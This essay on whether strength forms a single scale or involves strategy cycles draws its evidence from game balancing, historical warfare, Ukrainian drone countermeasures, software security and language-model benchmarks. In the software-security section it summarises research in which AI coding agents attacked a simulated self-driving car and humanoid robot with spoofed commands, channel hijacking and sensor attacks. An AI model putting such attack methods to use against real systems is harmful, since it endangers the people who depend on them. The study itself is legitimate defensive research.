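Designers mostly say they make these changes to keep play varied. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, for the test version of the 2026 overhaul, list "overall strategic diversity" as an aim. Years earlier, the StarCraft II designer David Kim proposed weakening one Terran weapon and strengthening another because players nearly always chose the first, according to GosuGamers' *Possible balance changes coming soon*. PtaQ (2026), in *July Balance Patch is live + slow transport modoption!*, announced better anti-aircraft weapons for the strategy game Beyond All Reason so that the late game "doesn't collapse into pure fighter spam".

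A balanced game can still have many cycles, depending on what "balanced" means. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) gives several definitions. Under one, every pairing of decks should be close to 50%, which rules out counters. Under another, each deck should win about half its games against the whole field. Rock-paper-scissors meets the second definition, even though one move always wins when two different moves meet. Riot's limits apply to a character's overall win rate, so they can narrow the gaps in a ranking without removing any cycles.

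### How much tuning an even game needs

*Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (Hernandez, Gbadamosi et al., 2020) automates the balancing of a small game. Each player picks one of three robots, named Torch, Nail and Saw after their weapons, and the robots fight on a 5-by-5 grid. Sixteen settings, such as health, damage and speed, define the robots and allow about 67 trillion combinations.

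A program searched for settings that would make every pairing even, and then for settings that would make the robots beat one another in a cycle. For each target, it tried 260 combinations and had computer players play 50 games per pairing, which took about 96 hours.

| Pairing | Result when the target was 50% | Result when the target was 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50% | 68% |
| Nail against Saw | 36% | 64% |
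| Torch against Nail | 52% | 69% |

The program came closer to its target when searching for a cycle than when searching for an even game, but this may be luck. It ran only one search for each target, and chance alone typically shifts a 50-game result by about seven points. The true rates are probably somewhat further from both targets, because the program kept whichever of its 260 noisy results looked best.

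The experiment shows more clearly how easily a designer can create a counter. In the cyclic version, Nail has 3 points of health instead of 4, so one touch of Torch's flame, which does 3 damage, destroys it. Other settings changed too, but the same three robots formed a strong cycle with one set of numbers and a mostly even game with another.

Rupp and Eckert (2025), in *Level the Level*, started with unequal players and tried to even the odds by redesigning the map. The players compete for food on a 6-by-6 grid. In one version, one player can act only every second turn, and in another, one player needs three items of food to win instead of five. These differences strongly favoured one side on the original maps.

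A trained program then rearranged the maps. It balanced 89.7% of the initially uneven maps for identical players, but only 56.5% when one player acted half as often. Larger gaps also took more training. Some maps counted as balanced because they kept both players away from the food and neither ever won.

### The confound, and a version that covers old games

If designers add counters to keep play interesting, cycles in their games are weak evidence about contests that nobody designed. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that StarCraft II is carefully balanced so that it does not favour just one strategy. Some of the roughly three million cycles in AlphaStar's league may therefore result from Blizzard's design choices more than from anything general about competition.

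Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that people prefer games that reward practice and allow several styles. Selection by this preference could have a similar effect on chess and Go without anyone intending it. People rarely use plain rock-paper-scissors to measure skill, since practice barely helps against an unknown opponent. A game with one easy winning strategy would also lose its appeal, because players could master it with little practice.

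If these preferences decide which games survive, popular games will tend to combine clear levels of skill with some cycling, even if other contests do not. The spinning-top shape might then reflect human taste, which would explain why theorists' games such as Blotto lack it. But theorists often choose games because they are hard to solve, so their games aren't a neutral sample of contests either.

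### Which way each bias points

Counters that designers build into a game make cycles look more common than they would otherwise. Patches probably add to the effect. Without patches, players would copy a dominant strategy and abandon the alternatives, but a patch weakens that strategy and brings the alternatives back. *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches* (2022), a study of more than 53 million Dota 2 matches, found that more severe patches led to larger changes in which characters players picked. Frequent patches may therefore keep players at an early stage of learning, before they have found the strongest strategies.

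Equal starting resources also favour cycles, because they remove advantages that might otherwise let one strategy beat all the others. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, a gap of 147 Elo points. If A gets extra resources worth 200 points against either opponent, and these points add to the existing gaps, its chance against B rises from 70% to 88% and its chance against C rises from 30% to 58%. A is now favoured against both, so there is no longer a cycle. With an advantage of only 100 points, A would have a 43% chance against C, and the cycle would remain.

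Both players in StarCraft II start every game with the same number of workers, whereas few companies, armies or species start every contest on equal terms with their rivals.

The preference for games that reward skill has the opposite effect. If every strategy has an equally good counter, practice doesn't help, and few people will take the game seriously or keep ratings for it. The games with the best records therefore make strength look more like a single scale than it may be elsewhere. The preference for varied styles partly offsets this, and nobody seems to have measured which preference matters more. For contests between very unequal sides, however, the largest bias is probably that games give neither side a resource advantage, so game records are likely to exaggerate how often the weaker side wins.

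### Cases that designed counters can't explain

Go is the best test of whether strategy cycles appear only because designers build them in. Its stones are all identical, and no designer made one style to beat another. Yet a program that otherwise plays like a novice learned to beat KataGo, so a game can have cycles that nobody designed.

Selection for human enjoyment doesn't explain that result well either. Go was popular long before anyone built these programs, and the weakness came from what the programs had learned, not from a counter that human players had enjoyed using. The attack also didn't depend on an equal start, since Pelrine beat a KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones. A moderate advantage broke the circle in the worked example, but KataGo, the stronger player, still lost through a specific mistake despite a huge advantage.

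Fixed budgets can also create counters that no designer added to improve play. In Blotto, for example, troops sent to one field can't be used on another. The same kind of trade-off produces counters in real wars.

### Contests without a designer

These cases suggest that cycles outside games are more likely when each side has to specialise and commit its resources before it can see what the other has done. They are also more likely when the sides are close in strength, because a good counter can then outweigh the gap. Even a much stronger opponent is vulnerable if it stays the same for a long time and someone has the resources to keep looking for its mistakes.

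Cycles are less likely when one side can prepare every counter at once, like a Blotto player with enough troops to defend every battlefield, or can wait to see an attack before responding. They should also be rarer when gains carry over from one contest to the next, because an early win, even a lucky one, can then grow into an advantage that no counter overcomes. A company that loses most of its customers has less to spend on its next attempt, whereas a StarCraft player who loses to an unusual opening starts the next game with a full set of workers.

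The lack of fixed rules in an undesigned contest could help either side. The loser may find a new counter that nobody had considered, whereas a losing Go player can't add a row to the board. The stronger side can also search for new options, and will often have more resources to do so.

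## Weapons, counter-weapons and security arms races

Wars and cyberattacks are a useful check on the evidence from games because no designer steps in when one weapon becomes too strong. A history in which each new weapon beats the last can be either a cycle, where an early method works again against the latest one, or an escalation, where the latest method beats all the earlier ones as well. Fighter aircraft have mostly been an escalation. A jet from 1950 could beat any biplane from 1917, and biplanes have not come back as an answer to jets. Telling the two patterns apart requires trying the oldest method against the newest, which rarely happens in a real war.

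### Four kinds of soldier

The historian Archer Jones described a cycle among pre-gunpowder armies in *The Art of War in the Western World* (1987). Jones sorted soldiers by whether they fought on foot or on horseback, and whether they fought hand to hand or from a distance:

| Type | How they fought | Advantage over |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy infantry | On foot, hand to hand, in close formation | Heavy cavalry |
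| Heavy cavalry | On horseback, charging with lances or swords | Light infantry |
| Light infantry | On foot, with bows, slings or javelins | Light cavalry |
| Light cavalry | On horseback, with bows or javelins | Heavy infantry |

Foot soldiers had the advantage over horsemen when both sides fought at close quarters or both used bows, and horsemen had it when one side fought at close quarters and the other used bows. Spearmen could hold off charging horsemen because a horse will not readily charge into a solid line of spears. Foot archers could shoot more steadily than horse archers, and more of them fitted into the same space. But foot archers had no wall of spears to stop a charge, and spearmen could not catch a horse archer.

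At Carrhae in 53 BC, about 10,000 Parthian horsemen, most of them archers, destroyed a Roman army roughly four times as large that consisted mainly of heavy infantry. Fifteen years later the Roman general Ventidius beat the Parthians from a hill. Rome still used heavy infantry, but it had added slingers, a type of soldier that counters horse archers, to support the legions.

Some advantages in the table apply only if the opponent chooses to fight. Spearmen could stop a cavalry charge but could not force the horsemen to attack, so a cavalry commander facing spearmen could ride away and fight elsewhere. A payoff matrix leaves out this option because it treats every pairing as a fight.

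Jones's scheme fits a true cycle, since old methods kept becoming useful again. Macedonian armies relied on long pikes in the fourth century BC and later lost to Roman legions, but pikes were effective again in the late Middle Ages, when Swiss pikemen beat knights. Gunpowder eventually ended the cycle. By about 1700 a soldier with a musket and bayonet could shoot like light infantry and hold off cavalry like heavy infantry, and European armies gave up the pike permanently. Kirkus Reviews notes that Jones writes mostly about European battlefields and says little about naval war, so the scheme may describe one region's armies better than warfare in general.

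### Combined arms

Armies can use several kinds of soldier together so that each protects the others from their counters, an approach called combined arms. At Falkirk in 1298, English knights could not break the Scottish formations of spearmen, but they could chase away the archers who supported them. English archers then shot gaps in the formations from a safe distance, and the knights charged through. In the traditional account of Bannockburn, 16 years later, Scottish horsemen scattered the English archers before they could do the same, and the Scottish spearmen won. Both battles involved the same types of soldier, but the outcome depended on whether the archers had protection.

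A combined force, like a mixed strategy, has no single counter. Suppose spearmen beat knights, knights beat archers, and archers beat spearmen. An army with a third of each type then breaks even against an army of any single type, just as an even mixture of moves does in rock-paper-scissors.

A combined force only partly resembles a mixed strategy. A mixed strategy works because the opponent cannot predict the choice, whereas a combined force still works when the enemy can see all of it. Its commander can also do better than break even by sending archers against spearmen and keeping them away from knights. In this respect the commander is more like the Blotto defender who holds a reserve until the attack begins.

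The drawback of fielding all three types of soldier is that an army has fewer of each and has to train them to work together. In the Second World War, most armies began with armoured divisions made up mostly of tanks, then moved towards a more even balance with infantry and artillery. Israeli commanders learned a similar lesson in October 1973, when tanks attacking with little infantry or artillery support lost heavily to Egyptian soldiers with guided missiles. The missile crews had to stay in place and steer each shot, so artillery and machine-gun fire could disrupt them. Israel added infantry and artillery support and kept using tanks.

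A cycle among weapons, like one among StarCraft units, need not produce a cycle among their users. An army that lacks a counter can often buy it, copy it or borrow it from an ally. A rich army can get counters to more threats at once, which brings results closer to a single scale of strength.

### Drones, jammers and cables in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly counters can follow one another. By 2023 both sides were using large numbers of small explosive drones, which pilots steer by radio while watching live video. They both responded with jammers, which drown out the radio link.

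Russia countered radio jamming with drones controlled through an optical fibre that unwinds as they fly, leaving no radio signal to jam. According to Russian sources cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), Russian forces first used one such model, the Prince Vandal of Novgorod, in combat on 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region. The head of the manufacturer claimed that the fibre broke in only one or two launches out of ten. The Kyiv Independent compares these drones to the TOW, an American anti-tank missile of the Cold War that was also guided by wire.

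The Guardian's *‘They cannot be jammed’* (2025) reported that by April 2025 a Ukrainian workshop was building cable drones too, with 10 or even 20 kilometres of fibre. People were also hanging netting between trees along important supply roads. That August, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), nobody had a countermeasure that worked on a large scale. Soldiers fired shotguns at the drones, or cut the fibre with scissors or a knife if they could see it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fiber-optic drones dodge jamming* describes how Ukrainian forces also looked for ways to detect the drones by heat and sound.

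The cable was also a weakness. A drone's fibre trails along the ground, so Ukrainian troops began setting up rotating barbed wire to snap any fibre lying across it, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Discover Ukrainian Solution to Fiber-Optic Drones*. But in February 2026, The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* still credited fibre-optic drones with giving Russia back the upper hand, although their bulky cable canisters made them easier to spot. Ukraine had just presented its own cable spool, the Silkworm, and was trying to rely less on Chinese ones.

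By September, fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). On 1 October, Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* described a fence-like device that snags and cuts the drones' cables. Its developer said it was already in use on the battlefield, according to the article's Romanian version, *„Sârmă ghimpată inteligentă”*. Later that month, Ukraine made anti-drone road netting a national standard in a defence strategy running to 2028. It had already covered more than 1,000 kilometres of road with nets (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*).

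These counters could form a cycle:

| | Jammer | Cable-cutting fence | Road netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled drone | Can stop it | No effect | Can stop it |
| Fibre-optic drone | No effect | Can stop it | Can stop it |

If one side defended itself only with jammers, the other should send fibre-optic drones. The defender should then switch to cable-cutting fences, the attacker should go back to radio, and the defender should bring back the jammers. In practice, as long as some enemy drones use radio, a sensible defender on either side keeps its jammers and adds fences and nets, which is another case of combined arms.

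Defences in Ukraine have therefore mostly accumulated so far, though some old ideas have come back. Wire guidance returned because jamming had made radio unreliable, and netting is useful again for much the same reason it would have been useful against the first radio drones. Confirming a full cycle would require evidence that radio drones had started succeeding again where defenders had given up jamming. None of these reports describes that, or compares how many drones get through with and without each defence.

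The weapons also spread between the armies too quickly for either to gain a lasting lead. Russia had the early advantage in fibre-optic drones, but within about two years they were the main type in at least one large Ukrainian force. Rating the armies by their drones in early 2025 would have measured how quickly each side copied the other. Research by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy suggests that this is normal. The Dupuy Institute explains that weapons became far deadlier over the centuries while average daily battle casualties fell, mainly because armies changed how they fought. Dupuy thought that fitting a weapon into tactics and organisation mattered much more than inventing it.

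### When weaker sides win wars

If armies can copy and combine weapons, a counter at the level of a whole war has to come from something other than weapons. Arreguín-Toft (2001) argued in *How the Weak Win Wars* that it comes from strategy. In this theory, a strong attacker chooses between conventional attack and "barbarism", meaning deliberate violence against civilians and other violations of the laws of war. A weak defender chooses between conventional defence and guerrilla warfare. The two conventional strategies are direct, aimed at the enemy's armed forces, while barbarism and guerrilla warfare are indirect, aimed at the enemy's will to fight.

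The theory predicts that the strong side usually wins if both sides use the same kind of approach, and that the weak side does much better if they use opposite kinds. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces Arreguín-Toft's later figures for wars from 1800 to 2003:

| | Strong side won | Weak side won | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76.8% | 23.2% | 151 |
| Opposite approach | 36.4% | 63.6% | 22 |

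These strategies form a cycle of four. Guerrilla warfare counters conventional attack, barbarism counters guerrilla warfare, conventional defence counters barbarism, and conventional attack counters conventional defence. The strong side wants the approaches to match and the weak side wants them to differ, as in the children's game of guessing which hand holds a coin. If the percentages were fixed payoffs, the strong side could choose each approach half the time and win about 57% of wars whatever the weak side did, compared with the 72% that strong sides actually won.

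Weak sides won 14 of the 22 mismatched wars. With so few cases, their underlying win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%, so the figures are not firm evidence that a mismatch makes the weak side the favourite. They are much better evidence that weak sides win more often in mismatched wars than in wars where both sides use the same approach, since a gap of 40 percentage points is very unlikely to be luck. But the percentages imply that most weak-side victories, 35 of 49, came in same-approach wars.

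The results also depend on how Arreguín-Toft coded the wars. He measured power by multiplying each side's armed forces by its population. A war counted as asymmetric if the strong side's figure, halved to allow for its commitments elsewhere, was still at least five times the weak side's. Because the measure is a product, a country with just over three times its opponent's soldiers and just over three times its population would qualify, which is a large advantage but less extreme than the threshold might suggest. Arreguín-Toft recorded each side's strategy in every major phase of a war, then classified the two sides' strategies for the whole war as either same or opposite. Many wars contain both guerrilla and conventional fighting, and knowing who won may influence a researcher's judgment of which mattered more.

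The strategies were also not assigned at random. A weak side can fight as guerrillas only if it has somewhere to hide and people willing to feed it, and those conditions would help it whatever the enemy did. The political scientist Jeffrey Record argued in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that weak sides seldom win without outside help. France supported the American rebels against Britain, and the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam. A measure that counts only the two main opponents underestimates the strength of a side with such help. Only 13% of cases were mismatched, which would be odd if weak sides could freely choose an approach that nearly tripled their chance of winning.

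Guerrilla victories also take time. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences notes that mismatched wars lasted significantly longer, which gave economic and political burdens more time to build up on the strong side. The weak side often wins because its opponent withdraws, as the United States did from Vietnam and the Soviet Union did from Afghanistan, both with most of their military power intact. Such a defeat depends on how much the strong side cares about the war as well as how well it can fight.

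### Biddle on skill and numbers

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, offers a different explanation of why larger forces lose. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that how an army uses its forces matters more than their number or technology. His "modern system" is a set of methods that armies developed in the First World War to survive heavy firepower. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups, and some keep the enemy under fire while others advance. Defenders also spread out, and place their positions in depth with reserves behind them, so that a breakthrough at one point does not destroy the whole line.

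Standard measures of size, such as population and number of troops, predicted the winners of the wars Biddle examined little better than a coin toss. Biddle also looked closely at battles where numbers or technology predicted one outcome and methods of fighting predicted another. In March 1918 the German army broke through British trench lines without an overwhelming advantage in numbers, after such attacks by both sides had failed for years. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and huge air support but failed to break through a deep German defence.

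Biddle's account explains upsets without a cycle. An army that uses the modern system better than another should do better against most opponents, not just one kind. If it wins with fewer soldiers, it was still the stronger army, and observers who judged strength by counting soldiers were wrong. Arreguín-Toft's theory does contain a cycle, because the best approach depends on what the opponent does. Wins by weaker sides are consistent with both accounts, so they support a cycle only if the same method succeeds against one enemy and fails against another of similar overall strength. Few wars are similar enough to allow that comparison, though the gap between Arreguín-Toft's two groups is some evidence for a cycle.

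### Attack and defence in software

Researchers can measure the results of attacks in computer security because the same attack can be repeated many times against the same target. Most software defences are fixed between updates, and attackers can often practise on a copy, so these defences share most of the conditions that made KataGo exploitable. Defenders respond with a patch, which may also contain mistakes.

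*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a security arms race between AI coding agents, which wrote programs to attack or protect a simulated robot. In each of eight generations, five attack programs took turns against a single defence program. The programs could not change during a match. Afterwards, each side's agents saw the results and the opponent's code, and revised their own.

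One experiment used a self-driving car that had to cover 60 metres of empty road. The early stages went as follows:

1. In the second generation all five attacks stopped the car from finishing in time, although the defender had tried to repair the false messages they sent.
2. The defender noticed that false obstacles, false speed limits and false stop requests all had the same effect in the end. In the third generation it added a backup driver that sent commands directly to the car's controls, and the car reached its goal in all five matches.
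3. The backup driver switched itself off whenever another program sent commands on the same channel. In the fourth generation one attacker deliberately did this, and the car crashed.
4. Later attacks went after the backup driver's own sensors, or convinced it that the car had already arrived. The defender added checks against these as well.

Over the 40 matches, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed six times. In a second experiment, a humanoid robot had to walk three metres. In 90 trials against attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, the defended robot reached its goal only 11 times. Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the defences fixed particular failures but did not provide lasting robustness.

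The remaining 30 humanoid trials used ten attacks that had not stopped the undefended robot. With the defence running, the robot reached its goal in only 14 of these trials, even though it always succeeded when the defence ran without an attack. Some of the attacks may have failed by chance the first time, since the researchers tried each one only once on the undefended robot. Still, the results are some evidence that a defence can give an attacker something new to exploit, much as the patch that stopped KataGo passing too early created a different weakness.

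Both sides adapted in the experiment, but it is unclear whether they were cycling or escalating, because Benaharon and colleagues did not systematically test old attacks against new defences. The race would have been an escalation if the eighth defence had stopped every earlier attack, but an early attack might have worked again if the agents had removed an old protection while adding a new one. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, which did include such tests, looked more like an escalation. Benaharon and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, on a simple task, so another run might have gone differently.

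Ordinary software probably shows both patterns. A good patch permanently stops an old attack on machines that install it, but the attack still works on machines without it. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. WannaCry did not beat the newest defence, so this was not a cycle. A cycle would need an update that brought back an old flaw, or a defender who dropped a protection because nobody seemed to be using the attack any more.

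### Broken cryptography

Cryptography is closer to a pure escalation. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly announced that each company, working independently with AI models it had not released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic systems on which internet security depends. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics behind these systems, they are as old as the systems themselves. The companies informed the US government and are keeping their methods secret, but they do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public.

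The two companies plan to replace the old systems rather than repair them. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, is a newer family of methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics and does not share the old systems' weaknesses. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Once an attack on a mathematical method exists, the method stays unsafe even after attackers move on to something else. Messages recorded years ago may also become readable.

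As in the attack on KataGo, a fixed target had survived many attempts by ordinary opponents but still had a flaw that a new kind of search could find. Cryptographers trust a system because people have repeatedly failed to break it, but those failures are evidence only about the attackers who tried. KataGo, however, lost to a program that was much worse at Go in general, whereas the new weaknesses turned up in work with some of the most capable AI models in existence. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that other groups will too once their models are good enough, as a single scale of strength would predict.

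But greater capability does not defeat every defence. Good encryption is designed to let a weak defender keep out a far stronger attacker. Adding one bit to a secret key makes almost no extra work for the defender but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A phone with a 128-bit key can therefore hold off any number of computers that can only guess, so an attacker needs a mathematical shortcut to get in. The new findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, but confidence in those standards also depends largely on the failure of past attacks, and the next attackers will have better models.

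## Language models: one capability number or several

Calling the AI models behind those cryptographic findings "the most capable" assumes that one number can rank systems that write code, prove theorems and play poker. That assumption fails if two models have different skill profiles, with each better at some tasks. It also fails if three models form a cycle at the same contest, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A sprinter and a marathon runner have different skill profiles, but that doesn't imply a cycle, because runners can still be ranked at any one distance.

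### From different profiles to a cycle

Combining several events can create a cycle that no single event has, and three real language models provide an example. On Game Arena, a site run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, language models play games against each other. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models there at up to ten games each. Three of the models have these Elo ratings:

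| | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,315 | 974 | 187 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,134 | 878 | 417 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 1,162 | 375 |

The three models have a clear order within each game, but the order differs between games. Gemini is ahead of Sol in chess and checkers, Sol is ahead of Opus in chess and poker, and Opus is ahead of Gemini in checkers and poker. Suppose two models play one game of each kind, and whoever wins at least two games wins the match. Ignoring draws, the ratings imply that Gemini would beat Sol in 56% of matches, Sol would beat Opus in 59%, and Opus would beat Gemini in 57%.

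The three models still form a cycle, though only narrowly, if all nine games they share count equally. Gemini leads Sol in five games, Sol leads Opus in five, and Opus leads Gemini in six. Two of those majorities depend on rating gaps of about four points or less, far below the margin of error, so another month of matches could easily reverse one of them and break the cycle.

If one side can choose the game, the models' different strengths across games matter even without a cycle. Gemini leads in chess, Opus in checkers and Sol in poker, so whichever model chose the game would be the favourite.

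### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Most comparisons of language models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assume that

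expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, a small gain in capability raises the score more.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test still share a scale, because other models' scores connect the tests they took. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

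One number per model reproduces the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, a simpler check that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. For each pair of benchmarks, it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

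Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch warns that a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlation could be much lower among models released in the same few months, which are the most likely to compete with each other.

Benchmarks can't reveal a head-to-head cycle, because each model takes the test alone and a list of scores always forms a ranking. Epoch also leaves Elo-style leaderboards out of the index, because its formula only works with scores between 0 and 1. The index is therefore evidence only about whether skill at one task carries over to others.

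### What the single number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns beyond general capability. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model scores high on it by doing well overall. The second component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and badly at vision and the hardest maths problems. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest all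 came from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Epoch had filled gaps in the table by copying values from similar models, which probably made the data look tidier than they are.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its capability number predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which combines text and images, while Gemini models did better.

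Epoch offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers invest in improving each one. Either world would produce much the same scores. In the deep world, however, a higher index should also predict success at tasks that nobody has trained for, while in the contingent world it could mean very little for those tasks. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

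Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the first component has been losing its grip. The comparison used four benchmarks, two of maths and one each of general knowledge and coding:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor now separates deep search from broad recall, but adds that four models are too few to confirm it. Four models are also too few to establish the fall. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture between 50% and 71% of the variation on average, so noise alone might produce the observed 64%. For eight models the range is 36% to 60%, so the earlier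 92% is real evidence of a common factor. Scores near the ceiling are a further problem, because once every model gets almost everything right, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

A single scale fails more clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. A version of the Epoch index with four axes separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. In August 2026 it placed the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge but still below human experts on puzzles.

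However, only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and repeated fits without extra assumptions produced different axes. The program's designers therefore had to build in the assumptions that experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every axis and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. The data are better evidence for having more than one dimension than for these four axes in particular.

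### How far rankings differ between games

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating of the 39 models in Game Arena, but its results vary widely between games. It came first in six of the nine games it played, second in two others, and last in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines to complete squares. Its rating there was 907 points below the leader's, which implies that it would win about one in 200 games against that model. Carbon wrote more per turn in Dots and Boxes than any other model, so it wasn't playing carelessly. Such an extreme result could come from a lack of skill or equally from a fault in how its moves reached the game.

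Other models have smaller gaps. Claude Opus 5 ranks 6th in checkers and 26th in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 7th in chess and 27th of 28 in poker. On average, two models are 235 points apart in a single game, which makes the stronger one a 79% favourite. On the combined scale, the average gap is only 92 points, which makes the higher-rated model a 63% favourite. Combining the games hides large advantages because one model's lead in one game offsets the other's lead in another.

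The combined rating also depends on the schedule, as ratings do whenever a single number fails to describe strength. Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and re-entered it using simulated games, concentrating on opponents with similar ratings. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The drop remained when the researchers replaced the random results with their expected values, so sampling noise cannot explain it.

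Even so, the top of the ranking was stable. Plomecka and colleagues combined the ten games in seven ways, such as averaging each model's rank across games. Six of the seven gave the same top four, as did dropping any one game. A few models are strong enough across most of these games that the choice of method hardly matters for them, but it often changes the order of models further down the list.

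Plomecka and colleagues did not test for cycles within a game, and they calculated their ratings on the assumption that there are none. They do report all 378 direct matches between Opus 5 and Sol across nine games, and in each game the score was within two standard errors of the one expected from the two models' ratings. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the models were rated almost level and Opus won 25 of 40 matches, which could easily happen by chance. The ratings are partly based on these same results, and some pairings had only four or eight matches, so the agreement rules out only a very large style effect between these two models.

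### SocialGym's test of the Elo model

He, Zhou and Sap (2026) provide a more direct test in *SOCIALGYM*. They had ten language models play 22 social games, including bargaining games, bluffing games and Werewolves, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate everyone else. They rated the models on the 18 competitive games and checked whether the gap between two models' ratings predicts results equally well against all opponents.

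For each model, He and colleagues grouped opponents by whether they were rated more than 30 Elo points higher, within 30 points, or more than 30 points lower. Some models had no opponents in one or two groups, which left 25 comparisons. In 21 of them, the actual win rate was within 2 percentage points of the Elo prediction, and the largest error was about 4 percentage points. Rating a model separately against each group changed its Elo rating by only 8 points on average.

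These results count against any broad tendency for models to do unusually well against the strong or the weak, but they would not reveal most cycles. Three models in an even cycle have equal ratings and fall into the "similar" group, where each one's win rates against the other two average exactly the predicted 50%. Pooling the 18 games could also hide cycles that run in opposite directions in different games. The fitting method guarantees part of the agreement, since it chooses ratings that match each model's total number of wins. GPT-5-mini's opponents were all in the weaker group, so its predicted 68% was almost certain to match its actual win rate.

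SocialGym gives much stronger evidence that models are good at different kinds of games. Its hidden-role games ranked the ten models almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.96, partly because they supplied 43% of the games. The correlation was 0.47 for bluffing games and 0.04 for the two economic games. He et al. split the results into random halves to measure the noise in each ranking, and found that noise could not explain differences this large.

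The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games. One was the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option. Choosing at random is an equilibrium there, so first place may mean little. Another was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants bribe an inspector to let contraband through. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took the bribe, which raised their own score but raised the smuggler's more. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, so it may have won through a simple habit that happened to suit the game.

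A model's skill can even differ between the two sides of one game. In The Resistance, a team tries to complete missions while hidden spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of the ten models on the team's side (1,296) but ranked in the middle as a spy (1,076).

### When a model is the judge

Many tasks have no winner, so researchers often ask a language model to judge the answers. Scoring each answer separately produces a ranking, as benchmark results do, but a judge that compares answers two at a time can rate A above B, B above C, and C above A.

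He and colleagues note that such judges are prone to favour an answer for its position or length, or because they wrote it. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good, and a judge always picks the one it reads first. Showing it A before B, B before C, and C before A will produce a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders would remove the cycle.

A judge without that bias can still produce a cycle. If accuracy, clarity and completeness replaced chess, checkers and poker in the table above, and the judge preferred whichever answer was better on two of the three, its verdicts would form the same cycle. A leaderboard built from such verdicts may therefore contain cycles that come from how the judge weighs answers, even if contests between the models would produce none.

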